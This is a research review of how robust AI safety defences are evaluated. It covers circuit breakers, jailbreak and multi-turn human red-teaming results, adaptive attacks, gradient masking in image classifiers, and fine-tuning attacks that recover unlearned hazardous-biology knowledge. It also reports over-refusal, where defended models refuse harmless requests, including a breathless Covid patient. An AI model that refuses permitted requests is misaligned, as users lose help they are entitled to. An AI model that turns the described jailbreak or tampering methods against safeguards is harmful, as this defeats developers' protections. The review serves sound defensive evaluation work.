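Similar attacks have saturated in tests of unlearning. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many adjustable vectors a tester must append to a prompt before a model produces a fact it has supposedly unlearned. Four to six vectors were enough for facts about Harry Potter, and about three were enough in a second experiment. With more optimisation steps, one or two were enough for every fact, and the counts did not differ significantly between unlearning methods. One possible explanation is that none of the methods had worked, but the test cannot show whether this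 is true because it extracts every fact from every model.

More optimisation does not always help an embedding-space attack recover unlearned knowledge. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) found that vectors optimised for many questions at once recovered more of it than vectors optimised for each question separately. The paper attributes this to overfitting. The attack becomes very good at producing its target words, but the model may not go on to give the rest of the answer.

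Zou and colleagues had called embedding access an unrealistically strong threat, which is a fair objection to the 100 per cent figure. Users of a hosted model send text and cannot change its embeddings. People who download a model can, but they can also retrain it to remove the defence, which is usually simpler. Schwinn and Geisler acknowledged that their result might not transfer straightforwardly to the threats language models face. The 100 per cent figure therefore does not show that a hosted model with circuit breakers is unsafe. But if success in embedding space is irrelevant to hosted models, the original 9.6 per cent figure was not evidence that they were safe either.

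### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses more requests of every kind will also answer fewer harmful ones. It therefore looks more robust when tested with plain prompts, although it has become no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

Zou and colleagues checked for this with 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Circuit breakers raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent, still far below the 20.6 per cent of Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 analysis by the research group Confirm Labs, instead used OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound suspicious, and found that the refusal rate rose from 4 to 38.5 per cent.

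Both results are probably right. Few people ask an assistant about anything it might refuse to discuss, so WildChat contains few requests that an overcautious model would wrongly refuse, while OR-Bench consists almost entirely of them. In the online discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a co-author described the model refusing a person with Covid who could barely breathe and wanted help getting treatment "without breaking the law". The co-author suspected that the model had shifted towards reacting to individual words. Another participant pointed out that this couldn't be the whole explanation, because the model also refused harmful requests that were in French or contained no obviously bad words.

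A third participant thought it acceptable for a model to refuse harmless requests that sound suspicious. A developer may decide that it is, but the improvement that comes from those refusals should then be attributed to a stricter policy, which any developer can adopt without a new method. Only the rest should count as robustness. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) criticises existing training-based defences more broadly for aiming to reduce harmful output without explicitly addressing over-refusal.

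Zou and colleagues ran one comparison that partly tests whether circuit breakers do more than make a model refuse more often. They trained a small classifier, or probe, to read Llama 3's internal representations and stop the answer if it detected harm. They set its threshold so that it refused 6.2 per cent of the WildChat requests, the same share as circuit breakers. Across five tests, attacks succeeded 6.8 per cent of the time against the better of two probes and 3.1 per cent against circuit breakers, even though the attacks did not try to evade the probe, which should have favoured it. This suggests that circuit breakers do more than raise the refusal rate, at least as measured on WildChat. The two defences might compare differently if matched on OR-Bench.

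### Human testers

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat interface. Up to three people independently attempted each of 240 HarmBench requests, spending at most 30 minutes each. An attack counted as successful only if a human reviewer, and then a language-model judge, classified it as successful.

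Li and colleagues compared the results with six automated attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, and counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded. They did not run these attacks on Cygnet, so its automated figure comes from Zou and colleagues.

| Defence | Automated attacks | Human testers | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
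| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet | 0.0% | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

Latent adversarial training trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal representations, and DERTA trains a model to stop partway through an answer and refuse.

This is some of the evidence that the 33-model study lacked. Three of the six automated attacks also appear in the campaign that Beyer and colleagues used as their target, and the human testers are closer to the determined attacker that campaign is meant to represent. For the three defences that Li and colleagues tested against both automated and human attacks, the automated attacks produced the right ranking but were a poor guide to the size of the differences. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training were less than two points apart under automated attack and almost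 24 points apart under human attack.

Cygnet's automated and human rankings also disagree. It had the best automated result of the four models and answered no plain harmful requests in the original evaluation, but people broke it more often than the simpler circuit-breaker model. With Cygnet included, the Spearman correlation is 0.8. Four models with the same base are far too few to estimate a correlation, and Cygnet's two figures come from different set-ups. Still, the proxy misranked the model with the most elaborate defence, and Li and colleagues warn against treating automated success rates as a proxy for human ones.

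More than 90% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took several turns. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examines how models represent such conversations internally. It focuses on Crescendo, an attack that starts with an innocent question, such as one about history, and approaches the harmful subject step by step. Circuit breakers learn from a set of harmful examples, and a harmful answer at the end of a long, mostly innocent conversation may produce rather different vectors from those the examples produce.

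The testers' comments fit this explanation. Several found that particular terms seemed to trigger the gibberish, and that once it started they had to abandon the conversation. They got further by being indirect. One recalled that even a general question about what doctors do could end in gibberish when the answer turned to disease.

Circuit breakers did best of the four defences in this test, with an attack success rate 19 percentage points below Cygnet's. Li and colleagues did not have people attack the undefended model, so we don't know how much circuit breakers improved on ordinary Llama 3.

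### Attacks that adapt to the model

Most automated jailbreak attacks try to make a fixed opening, such as "Sure, here is", more likely. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, point out that a model can produce the opening without going on to produce anything harmful. In one of their examples, the attack made the opening more than 60 per cent likely, but the model's continuation was harmless. Circuit breakers make this outcome much more common, so the likelihood of the opening becomes a weaker sign of whether the attack will produce harmful output.

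Geisler and colleagues changed the goal of the search. Their version samples the model's own answers, has a judge score how harmful they are, and looks for prompts that raise the score. On 200 HarmBench requests, the change raised GCG's success rate from 35 to 73 per cent on ordinary Llama 3, and from 2 to 23 per cent on Llama 3 with circuit breakers.

The abstract gives the second increase as 2 to 50 per cent, but the figure comparable to the 2 per cent is 23 per cent. The 50 per cent comes from an easier set of requests, those on which an attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, and the search also started from the harmful answers that attack had produced.

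In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported a 100 per cent success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench. They had a language model propose prompts, scored the results, and trained the proposing model on the scores. The attack uses only text, so the objection that access to embeddings is unrealistic does not apply. They checked the successes by hand to make sure the attack had not merely fooled the judge. They attacked 12 defences in all and also succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the others, although the papers introducing these defences had mostly reported rates near zero.

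Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure of circuit breakers to training against a fixed set of known attacks, which does not generalise to new ones. That explanation fits the other two defences in the group better, because Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on harmful text rather than on attacks to avoid this problem. The attack success rate is still 100 per cent, but the reason for it may be different.

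The results also leave open how much harder circuit breakers make an attacker's work. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks large computing budgets and say that they were not trying to measure how hard each defence is to break. A defence that turns a five-minute job into a day's work would still show a 100 per cent attack success rate. One critic of the refusals, who worked on *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, also called the method a major step forward. The later results are consistent with that view, but they rule out reading the original figures as the chance that a capable attacker will fail.

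Researchers were still using representation rerouting in 2026, though often as an obstacle for testing other methods. In *Reference-Grafting*, it defeated every fixed intervention the study tried on a locked model. Other defences that rely on internal representations have had similar trouble. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports breaking and rebuilding such defences. Its proposed detector reads a model's tendency to refuse at several layers and text positions, whereas an earlier detector read only the last position.

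### Too weak or too strong

Geisler and colleagues' results show that a better-matched test can separate models more clearly. Standard GCG separated Llama 3 with and without circuit breakers by 33 percentage points, and a stronger version of GCG separated them by 50. The retuned embedding-space attack, which is even stronger, didn't separate them at all.

A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose a test of strength s succeeds on a model of resistance r with probability 1/(1 + e^−(s − r)), and two models' resistances differ by 2.2. A weak test might succeed 5.2 per cent of the time on one and 0.6 per cent on the other. A medium-strength test would succeed 75 and 25 per cent of the time, and a very strong one 99.4 and 94.8. The gap is widest when s is halfway between the two resistances, and it shrinks towards zero as s moves away from that point in either direction.

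The best attack strength therefore depends on the models being tested. An attack that distinguishes between ordinary chat models may be far too weak for a model with a new defence, and would then rarely succeed. Success rates near zero or 100% tell the evaluator little about which model is more robust, but only a rate near zero could be mistaken for a reason to release a model.

One way round saturation is to measure how much effort an attack takes instead of whether it eventually works, but effort is hard to measure. In the study by Li and colleagues, people broke the circuit-breaker model least often, yet their successes against it took less time on average than those against Cygnet or latent adversarial training. These averages leave out every attempt that failed within the half-hour limit, so a defence that stops all the difficult attacks can look quick to break.

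Counting attempts is a cleaner test. In a best-of-N attack, the attacker sends many random variations of a request until one works, and the success rate rises with the number of attempts along a fairly regular curve. John Hughes, who worked on this attack, reported that circuit breakers changed the curve's starting point and, slightly, its slope. In an earlier study of a different attack, adversarial training changed only the starting point.

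Suppose the attack success rate after N tries is e^(−aN^−b), where a sets the starting point and b the slope. A lower b is better for the defence, but a proxy that uses one try per request can't detect it. Two models with a 1 per cent success rate on the first try have the same a, yet after 1,000 tries the rate is 56 per cent if b is 0.3 and 31 per cent if b is 0.2. If ordinary models had the higher slope and a model with circuit breakers had the lower one, a tester who applied the ordinary slope to both would predict 56 per cent for the second model instead of 31, and the single-try results would not reveal the error.

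## Image classifiers that defeated the standard attack without being robust

The embedding-space attack that first failed against circuit breakers follows a gradient. Image classifier researchers had relied on gradient attacks for years, and between 2018 and 2022 they documented many defences that made such attacks fail but left the classifier easy to fool.

### How a gradient attack works, and how it fails

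An image classifier scores each possible class, such as "cat" or "lorry". An attacker looks for a change to the image, too small for a person to notice, that makes a wrong class score highest. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker may usually change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier classifies correctly under every permitted change.

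Nobody can try every permitted change, so the standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one step:

x ← P(x + η · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)))

Here x is the image, y is its correct class, and L is a loss that grows as the classifier's probability for y falls. The gradient ∇ₓL shows which direction to change each colour value to raise the loss. The attack moves every value by η in that direction, and P pulls back any value past the limit.

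A successful attack shows that the image is vulnerable, but when an attack fails, a better search might still have succeeded. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the model look safer than it is.

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradient is useless to an attacker even though adversarial images still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause it. A defence may contain a non-differentiable step, such as rounding, where most small changes to the input don't change the output, so the gradient is zero. It may alter the image at random, so a gradient computed on one run is wrong for the next. Or it may apply a long series of repeated computations to the image, which makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or become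 extremely large.

Saturated outputs can have the same effect. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. With two classes, its gradient contains the factor 1 − p. If the two scores are 2 and 1, p is 0.73 and the factor is 0.27. Multiplying both scores by 1,000 changes no decision, but the factor becomes e^−1000, which a computer rounds to zero.

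*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published model that withstood the standard attack without being robust. A gradient attack with the usual loss reduced its accuracy only from 81.30 per cent on unaltered images to 79.67 per cent, but a broader set of attacks reduced it to 40.22 per cent. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made the gradient attack much more effective. The problem can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary networks that read marked ballots, because the networks were so confident that the gradient calculation failed numerically.

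### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, all of which were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradients that the standard attack could not use. New attacks designed to get around this problem broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

When a defence included a step without a usable gradient, the attackers ran the defence as normal but calculated the gradient as if that step were a similar, smooth function. Often they could treat the step as leaving the image unchanged. This technique is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. For defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many runs. The table gives one example of each kind of masking.

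| Defence | Source of the masking | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Non-differentiable step | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, which redraws the image with a generative model | Long repeated computation | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-step scale becomes 1111110000. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80 per cent accuracy under an attack they had designed. Adversarial training alone gave about 47 per cent in the tests by Athalye and colleagues. The combination looked better on these figures, but it scored only 30 per cent under the adapted attack. Adding the encoding had made the adversarially trained model weaker, apparently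 because the model had trained against an attack that did not work properly.

The original paper already included evidence that the defence might not be robust. Adversarial images made for a different model lowered the accuracy to 67 per cent, so an attacker who knew less about the defence did better than one who knew everything about it.

The two defences that did not rely on masking both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove their inventors' claims. A failed gradient attack was therefore reasonable evidence of robustness for these two models but very poor evidence for the other seven.

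### AutoAttack and the models it suits

Adapting an attack to each defence took expert work, so Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a stronger test that needs no adjustment. It runs four attacks and counts the defence as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are gradient attacks that set their step sizes automatically, one using the usual loss and the other using a loss that stays the same when all the classifier's scores are multiplied by a constant. The third searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients.

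Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components. All but one had lower accuracy than their developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Nine further tests on randomised defences all gave lower accuracy than reported.

Across the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at the usual limit, scores under a simple gradient attack with the usual loss only weakly predict scores under the full AutoAttack (Spearman correlation 0.17), even though AutoAttack includes that gradient attack. Six models account for most of the disagreement. Each scored more than 20 points higher under the gradient attack than under AutoAttack, and one of them had the highest score of all 25 under the gradient attack (89.48 per cent) and the lowest under AutoAttack (0.00 per cent). Without these six, the correlation is 0.91.

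Removing the worst-fitting models would improve any correlation, but there is some separate evidence that these six form a distinct group. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) compared a one-step gradient attack with AutoAttack and found that the results correlated except for outlier networks that masked their gradients. Two of the six misfits were trained with Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, which are among the methods the paper linked to masking.

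Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, used AutoAttack as the basis of a public leaderboard, which accepts a model only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradient with respect to the image is not generally zero.
- It always gives the same output for the same image.
- It does not run an optimisation loop while classifying.

The leaderboard's creators argue that defences which break these conditions often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test works for all of them. They chose to exclude some defences to keep the measurement reliable, and promised to lift the conditions if someone found a reliable standard test for the excluded defences.

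The conditions in effect describe the models for which AutoAttack is a valid proxy. They concern a model's design, so a developer can check them before running any test.

Even a simple gradient attack can do well on models that meet the conditions. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for RobustBench models trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For eleven of these models, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points higher under 100 steps of PGD than under AutoAttack, and the models ranked almost the same under both attacks (Spearman correlation of about 0.99).

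Meeting the conditions is no guarantee, however. One model on the leaderboard had a reported accuracy of 52.4 per cent, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50 per cent. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced it further, to 7.40 per cent. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, yet it had beaten the attacks that do, so Croce and colleagues added an automatic warning for such cases. The leaderboard also encourages outside researchers to submit attacks designed for a particular model.

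### Defences that adapt at test time

Some defences break the third condition by running an optimisation process on every image they receive, either to clean the image or to adjust the classifier. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine of these defences in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, using attacks suited to each, and found all nine less robust than reported. Five examples, all on CIFAR-10, show how much the results varied.

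| What the defence does | Reported accuracy | Accuracy when retested | Underlying model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds noise to the image, then removes it with a learned model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Adjusts the image until altered copies get similar answers | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Adjusts the image to raise the classifier's confidence | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Adjusts the image until a detector finds no sign of attack | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
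| Adds a layer designed to settle into stable states | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |

The first defence gave some protection to a model that had none, but less than half as much as its inventors had reported. The second added 3.7 points but took 518 times as much computing time as the model alone. The third added nothing. The last two weakened their underlying models, as did two others among the nine.

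Some evaluations of these defences used AutoAttack to make adversarial images for the underlying model, then tested the defended model on those images. This was misleading because AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails. The underlying models were already fairly robust, so most of the supposedly adversarial images were unaltered photographs.

With the stable-state defence, the model classified 60.9 per cent of images from AutoAttack correctly, apparently seven points better than the underlying model. Its accuracy was only 52.2 per cent on images from a gradient attack that kept its unsuccessful attempts.

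The most effective attack differed between defences, although each attack combined known techniques. Croce and colleagues therefore recommended a set of steps for designing an attack, and warned that attacks made for fixed models are not guaranteed to work on adaptive ones.

Diffusion purifiers defend a classifier by adding noise to an image and removing it step by step. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that AutoAttack succeeded less often against them than PGD, the simpler attack it was meant to improve on, when PGD's gradients were averaged over many runs. This version of PGD reduced the accuracy of one such defence, DiffPure, to 46.84 per cent.

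### What evaluations have found since 2025

The standard test has hardly changed since these studies. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench, which still uses AutoAttack, as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness.

AutoAttack also failed recently against a defence that uses neither randomness nor a test-time loop. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers with an extra "dummy" class for each real one. During training, the developers steer adversarial pictures of cats towards "dummy cat", and in use the classifier reports "dummy cat" as "cat". An ordinary attack lowers the score for "cat", which tends to move the image into "dummy cat", so the final answer is still "cat".

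Yu and colleagues designed an attack that pushes down both scores. It reduced one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 29.52 per cent, compared with 58.61 per cent under AutoAttack, and used 1,000 steps where AutoAttack used 4,900. The two attacks ranked three versions of the defence in opposite orders on CIFAR-10, but in the same order on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The leaderboard's conditions were based on how earlier defences had defeated gradient attacks, and the dummy classes defeated those attacks in a new way.

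Methods of getting round masking also have limits. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA works well against defences that blur or compress the image but much less well against diffusion purifiers. A blurred image is close to the original, so treating the blur as no change gives a usable gradient. A diffusion purifier alters even a clean image substantially, which makes the same approximation inaccurate. A tester who relied on BPDA because it broke the 2018 defences could therefore overestimate the robustness of a newer one.

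A defence that a standard test cannot assess may still be robust. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct each image. One showed classic gradient masking and was vulnerable to adapted attacks, but two that produce especially realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy.

There is still no general replacement for expert evaluation. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that no single procedure for handling gradient masking covers fixed models, randomised models, models that take several kinds of input, and agents. Researchers have broken many language-model defences in similar ways, and *Position* (2025) argues that robustness is even harder to evaluate in language models than in image classifiers.

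AI systems may eventually make adapted attacks easy enough for routine use. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published image defences without help. The best combination of agents broke 87 per cent of the defences written as exercises but only 37 per cent of those from real research. Current models would probably do better.

A proxy can also appear to fail because the target measure is wrong. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that reconstruct a model's training data. Earlier work had suggested that defences against these attacks also make a model less robust to adversarial images, so robustness could predict leakage. Several newer defences seemed to break this relation, but their developers had measured leakage with fixed attacks, which the defences disrupted by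 changing the gradients. When the attacks were adapted and their results were judged more reliably, the relation predicted leakage much better, even for defences not used to fit it.

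## Tampering attacks as predictors across 65 unlearned models

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a proxy fitted on some defences would predict the results of another, which Beyer and colleagues did not report. The test covered 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained to forget hazardous biology. Che, Casper and colleagues used tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or internal activations, to predict how much of the knowledge an attacker could recover through prompts alone.

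A model that withstands strong enough tampering should also withstand prompts. Zou and colleagues reason similarly about embedding-space attacks. Che and colleagues compare this to designing a building for several times the load it will carry.

### The unlearning methods and the attacks

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to the same starting model. Gradient difference trains the model to predict hazardous text badly and ordinary text well. RMU, RepNoise and representation rerouting (the circuit-breaker method) disturb the model's internal vectors for hazardous text, and a variant of RMU adds latent adversarial training. ELM trains the model to write like someone who doesn't know the subject, and PB&J applies projections to the model's activations. TAR trains the model to resist later fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Che and colleagues took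 eight checkpoints from each method and added one publicly released TAR model, for a total of 65 models.

Che and colleagues measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Each question has four answers, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. The original Llama 3 scored 70 per cent. For every model and attack, they recorded how many percentage points of accuracy the attack recovered.

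Beyer and colleagues also used three of the five input attacks (GCG, BEAST and a form of PAIR) in their campaign. The other two were AutoPrompt, which is an older search guided by gradients, and a handwritten preamble that presented the questions as part of an answer key checked by experts. Each attack had to work on all the questions with the same text, so it could not succeed by forcing a particular answer.

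Two of the six tampering attacks adjust vectors inside the model, one at the embedding layer and one at a later layer. Another deletes the 15 per cent of weights that matter least. The other three fine-tune the model, one on Wikipedia text ("benign" fine-tuning) and two on biology papers (adversarial fine-tuning). Of the two adversarial attacks, one changes every weight and the other trains a small set of added weights (LoRA).

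Tampering also took less computing. GCG needed at least 5,120 passes through the model to build its prompts, whereas no fine-tuning attack took more than 50 training steps. (The abstract gives a maximum of 16, but the listed settings include runs of 25 and 50.)

### Ranking models and setting a ceiling

An evaluator could use a tampering attack to rank models by how vulnerable they are to prompts, or to set an upper bound on what prompts could recover. Different attacks suited these two purposes.

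The gentler attacks (embedding-space attacks, latent-space attacks, pruning and benign fine-tuning) were best at ranking models by how much the best input attack could recover. They all tended to recover more from the models where that attack also recovered more. Adversarial fine-tuning was best at estimating an upper bound, since the better of its LoRA and full versions recovered at least as much as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models.

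Che and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds a few combined scores that capture most of the variation in a larger set. Three components explained 89 per cent of the variation across the eleven attacks. This supports the idea that a few underlying properties determine how models fare, but the five input attacks were already highly correlated with one another (0.78 to 0.97). The main component separated adversarial fine-tuning from the other attacks, which is consistent with fine-tuning being a useful upper bound but a poor guide to how models rank.

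The AI Security Institute supplied another input attack that most of the team couldn't access, which makes it a better stand-in for an unknown attacker than five published methods. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Correlations with the attack were weaker, though pruning and benign fine-tuning results still correlated with its results. The institute also had its own test of hazardous biology, and scores on it correlated with WMDP-Bio scores at 0.64. After Che and colleagues controlled for that correlation, most tampering results on WMDP-Bio predicted little about results on the institute's test. A proxy that predicts the results of a new attack may therefore not predict results on a new set of questions.

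The analysis closest to a developer's situation is a regression that predicts the success of the best input attack from the results of a few other attacks. Che and colleagues fitted it without any of the models from one unlearning method, tested it on those models, and repeated this for each method. With four predictors, the best combination of input attacks gave a correlation of 0.77, and adding tampering attacks to the choice raised it to 0.83. (The appendix presents the comparison in R², the share of variance explained, and puts the gain at 0.05 to 0.1.)

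This is evidence that prediction can carry over to an unlearning method not used in the fitting. However, most of the predictive power came from the input attacks, and the gain from tampering may be smaller than it looks. With one input attack set aside as unknown, the remaining five gave only 5 possible sets of four predictors. Adding six tampering attacks raised that to 330, including the original 5, so the best score could only stay the same or rise, even if the tampering results were noise.

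Che and colleagues think the test understates the value of tampering, because a truly new attack might resemble the known ones less than these input attacks resembled each other. That may be right, but when they predicted the success of each input attack instead of the worst case, tampering results did not consistently improve the predictions.

### How much evidence 65 models provide

All 65 models derive from Llama 3 8B, and 64 of them come from eight unlearning methods, with eight models per method. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the models are not independent and treat their p-values only as rough guides. For judging whether the results apply to a ninth method, the effective sample size is closer to eight than to 65.

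Checkpoints can also create a correlation by themselves, as in Beyer and colleagues' circuit-breaker run. With the unlearned models, this can happen because an early checkpoint has forgotten little, so any attack has little to recover.

Che and colleagues reduced this problem by giving more weight to models with a high "unlearning score". The score is the fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy minus the fall in general ability, divided by the largest possible fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy. Half of the general-ability measure is the MT-Bench score, and the other half comes from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and AGIEval. With representation rerouting, WMDP-Bio accuracy fell by 44 points out of a possible 45 and general ability fell by 1, so the score is 43/45, or 0.96. With TAR, WMDP-Bio accuracy fell by 42 points and general ability by 38, so the score is 0.09.

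The weighting is sensible, since few people would want a model that had lost so much general ability. But even the best TAR checkpoint counted only about a tenth as much as the best representation rerouting checkpoint. The correlations therefore provide very little evidence about TAR, the only one of the eight methods that largely withstood fine-tuning in this study.

A second experiment used nine existing versions of Llama 3, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack on the eight safety-trained models, but there was no clear correlation between tampering and input attacks. With only nine models, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so a moderate one could easily have gone unnoticed. Tampering did correlate well with Cascade, a proprietary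 multi-turn attack, but it generally did not succeed more often than Cascade, so its success rate was not an upper bound on Cascade's.

### Two methods that prompts could not tell apart

The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy for the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score from each method, along with its MT-Bench score out of ten.

| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
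|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

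Representation rerouting and TAR look equally secure under input attacks but differ by 30 points under tampering attacks. Representation rerouting had the best unlearning score, yet the knowledge was evidently still in its weights. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 texts from non-hazardous biology papers raised accuracy on the unlearned material by more than 25 points.

For representation rerouting, the ceiling was 38 points above what the input attacks achieved. That gap may overstate how pessimistic the ceiling is for a hosted model, because the input attacks were general-purpose and limited to a single turn. Circuit breakers had looked very strong against such attacks until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. The true figure for a determined attacker could be anywhere between 28 and 66 per cent, or higher.

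Such a ceiling also barely separates the methods, because seven of the eight ended between 57 and 71 per cent after the best tampering attack. Across the eight models, the Spearman correlation between the two post-attack accuracies is about −0.16, or about 0.31 if the points recovered are used instead. With so few models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

The ceiling would be most useful to a developer when it is low, because it would then support a claim that nobody can extract the knowledge. TAR is the only method in the table with a low ceiling, so the claim that fine-tuning gives an upper estimate depends heavily on whether TAR's 36 per cent is right.

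### Defences trained against fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR. It starts from a model that has already undergone a simpler form of unlearning. At each training step, TAR simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on hazardous text for up to 64 steps, and measures how confidently the attacked model predicts such text. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would leave the model more uncertain. In symbols, training minimises

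λ₁ · E[L(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ),

where θ is the model's weights, E is the average over simulated attacks, L is low when the attacked model is uncertain about hazardous text, and L_retain penalises damage to ordinary abilities.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the resulting model with 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. After the attacks, accuracy on WMDP-Bio averaged 35.2 per cent, compared with 64.9 per cent for RMU. Accuracy on MMLU questions outside the restricted subject fell from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent. They reported that resistance varied when attacks used LoRA-type methods or some unfamiliar learning rates.

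They also built a version of TAR for refusing harmful requests and compared it with circuit breakers. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 84.8 per cent of the time on the circuit-breaker model, 72.5 per cent on ordinary Llama 3 and 63.9 per cent on the TAR model. Circuit breakers had made Llama 3 much harder to attack through prompts, but after fine-tuning, the circuit-breaker model was easier to attack than the ordinary one.

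An average over 26 attacks should not be used as an upper bound, because an attacker needs only one that works. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. The published results fell within the range of these runs, but the most successful run of each attack raised WMDP-Bio accuracy above 60 per cent, close to the undefended model's accuracy.

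They also found that many runs failed because the gradients in the first few training steps on a TAR model are enormous, so the attacker's early updates wreck the model. Starting with very small updates, increasing their size over 100 steps and then gradually reducing it avoided the damage and made the attack far more reliable. TAR had therefore made the standard attack unstable without removing the knowledge, much as some image classifiers had given attackers unusable gradients. Che and colleagues' attacks were also much shorter, at most 50 steps compared with 1,000 for Qi and colleagues, so the 36 per cent is best read as the result of a weak attack.

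Qi and colleagues raised an earlier TAR model's score on WMDP-Bio without any fine-tuning. The model scored about 25 per cent in the usual format, but over 45 per cent when they put the same questions into Llama 3's chat format and read the answers from its full replies. Tamirisa and colleagues released a second version that did not have this problem, but its general abilities were still badly damaged. It scored 4.8 per cent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4 per cent for ordinary Llama 3, and it often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

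RepNoise, another defence designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning, gives equally unstable results. The paper that introduced it, *Representation Noising* (2024), reports that at the same learning rate, the defence survived three rounds of fine-tuning with one random seed but failed after one round with another. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reran one attack on RepNoise with three seeds and got harmfulness scores of 9.63, 46.21 and 42.20. A competing defence, BECON, scored about 33 or 34 each time. RepNoise looked much safer than BECON with the first seed but less safe with the other two, so an evaluator who ran the attack once could have ranked the defences either way.

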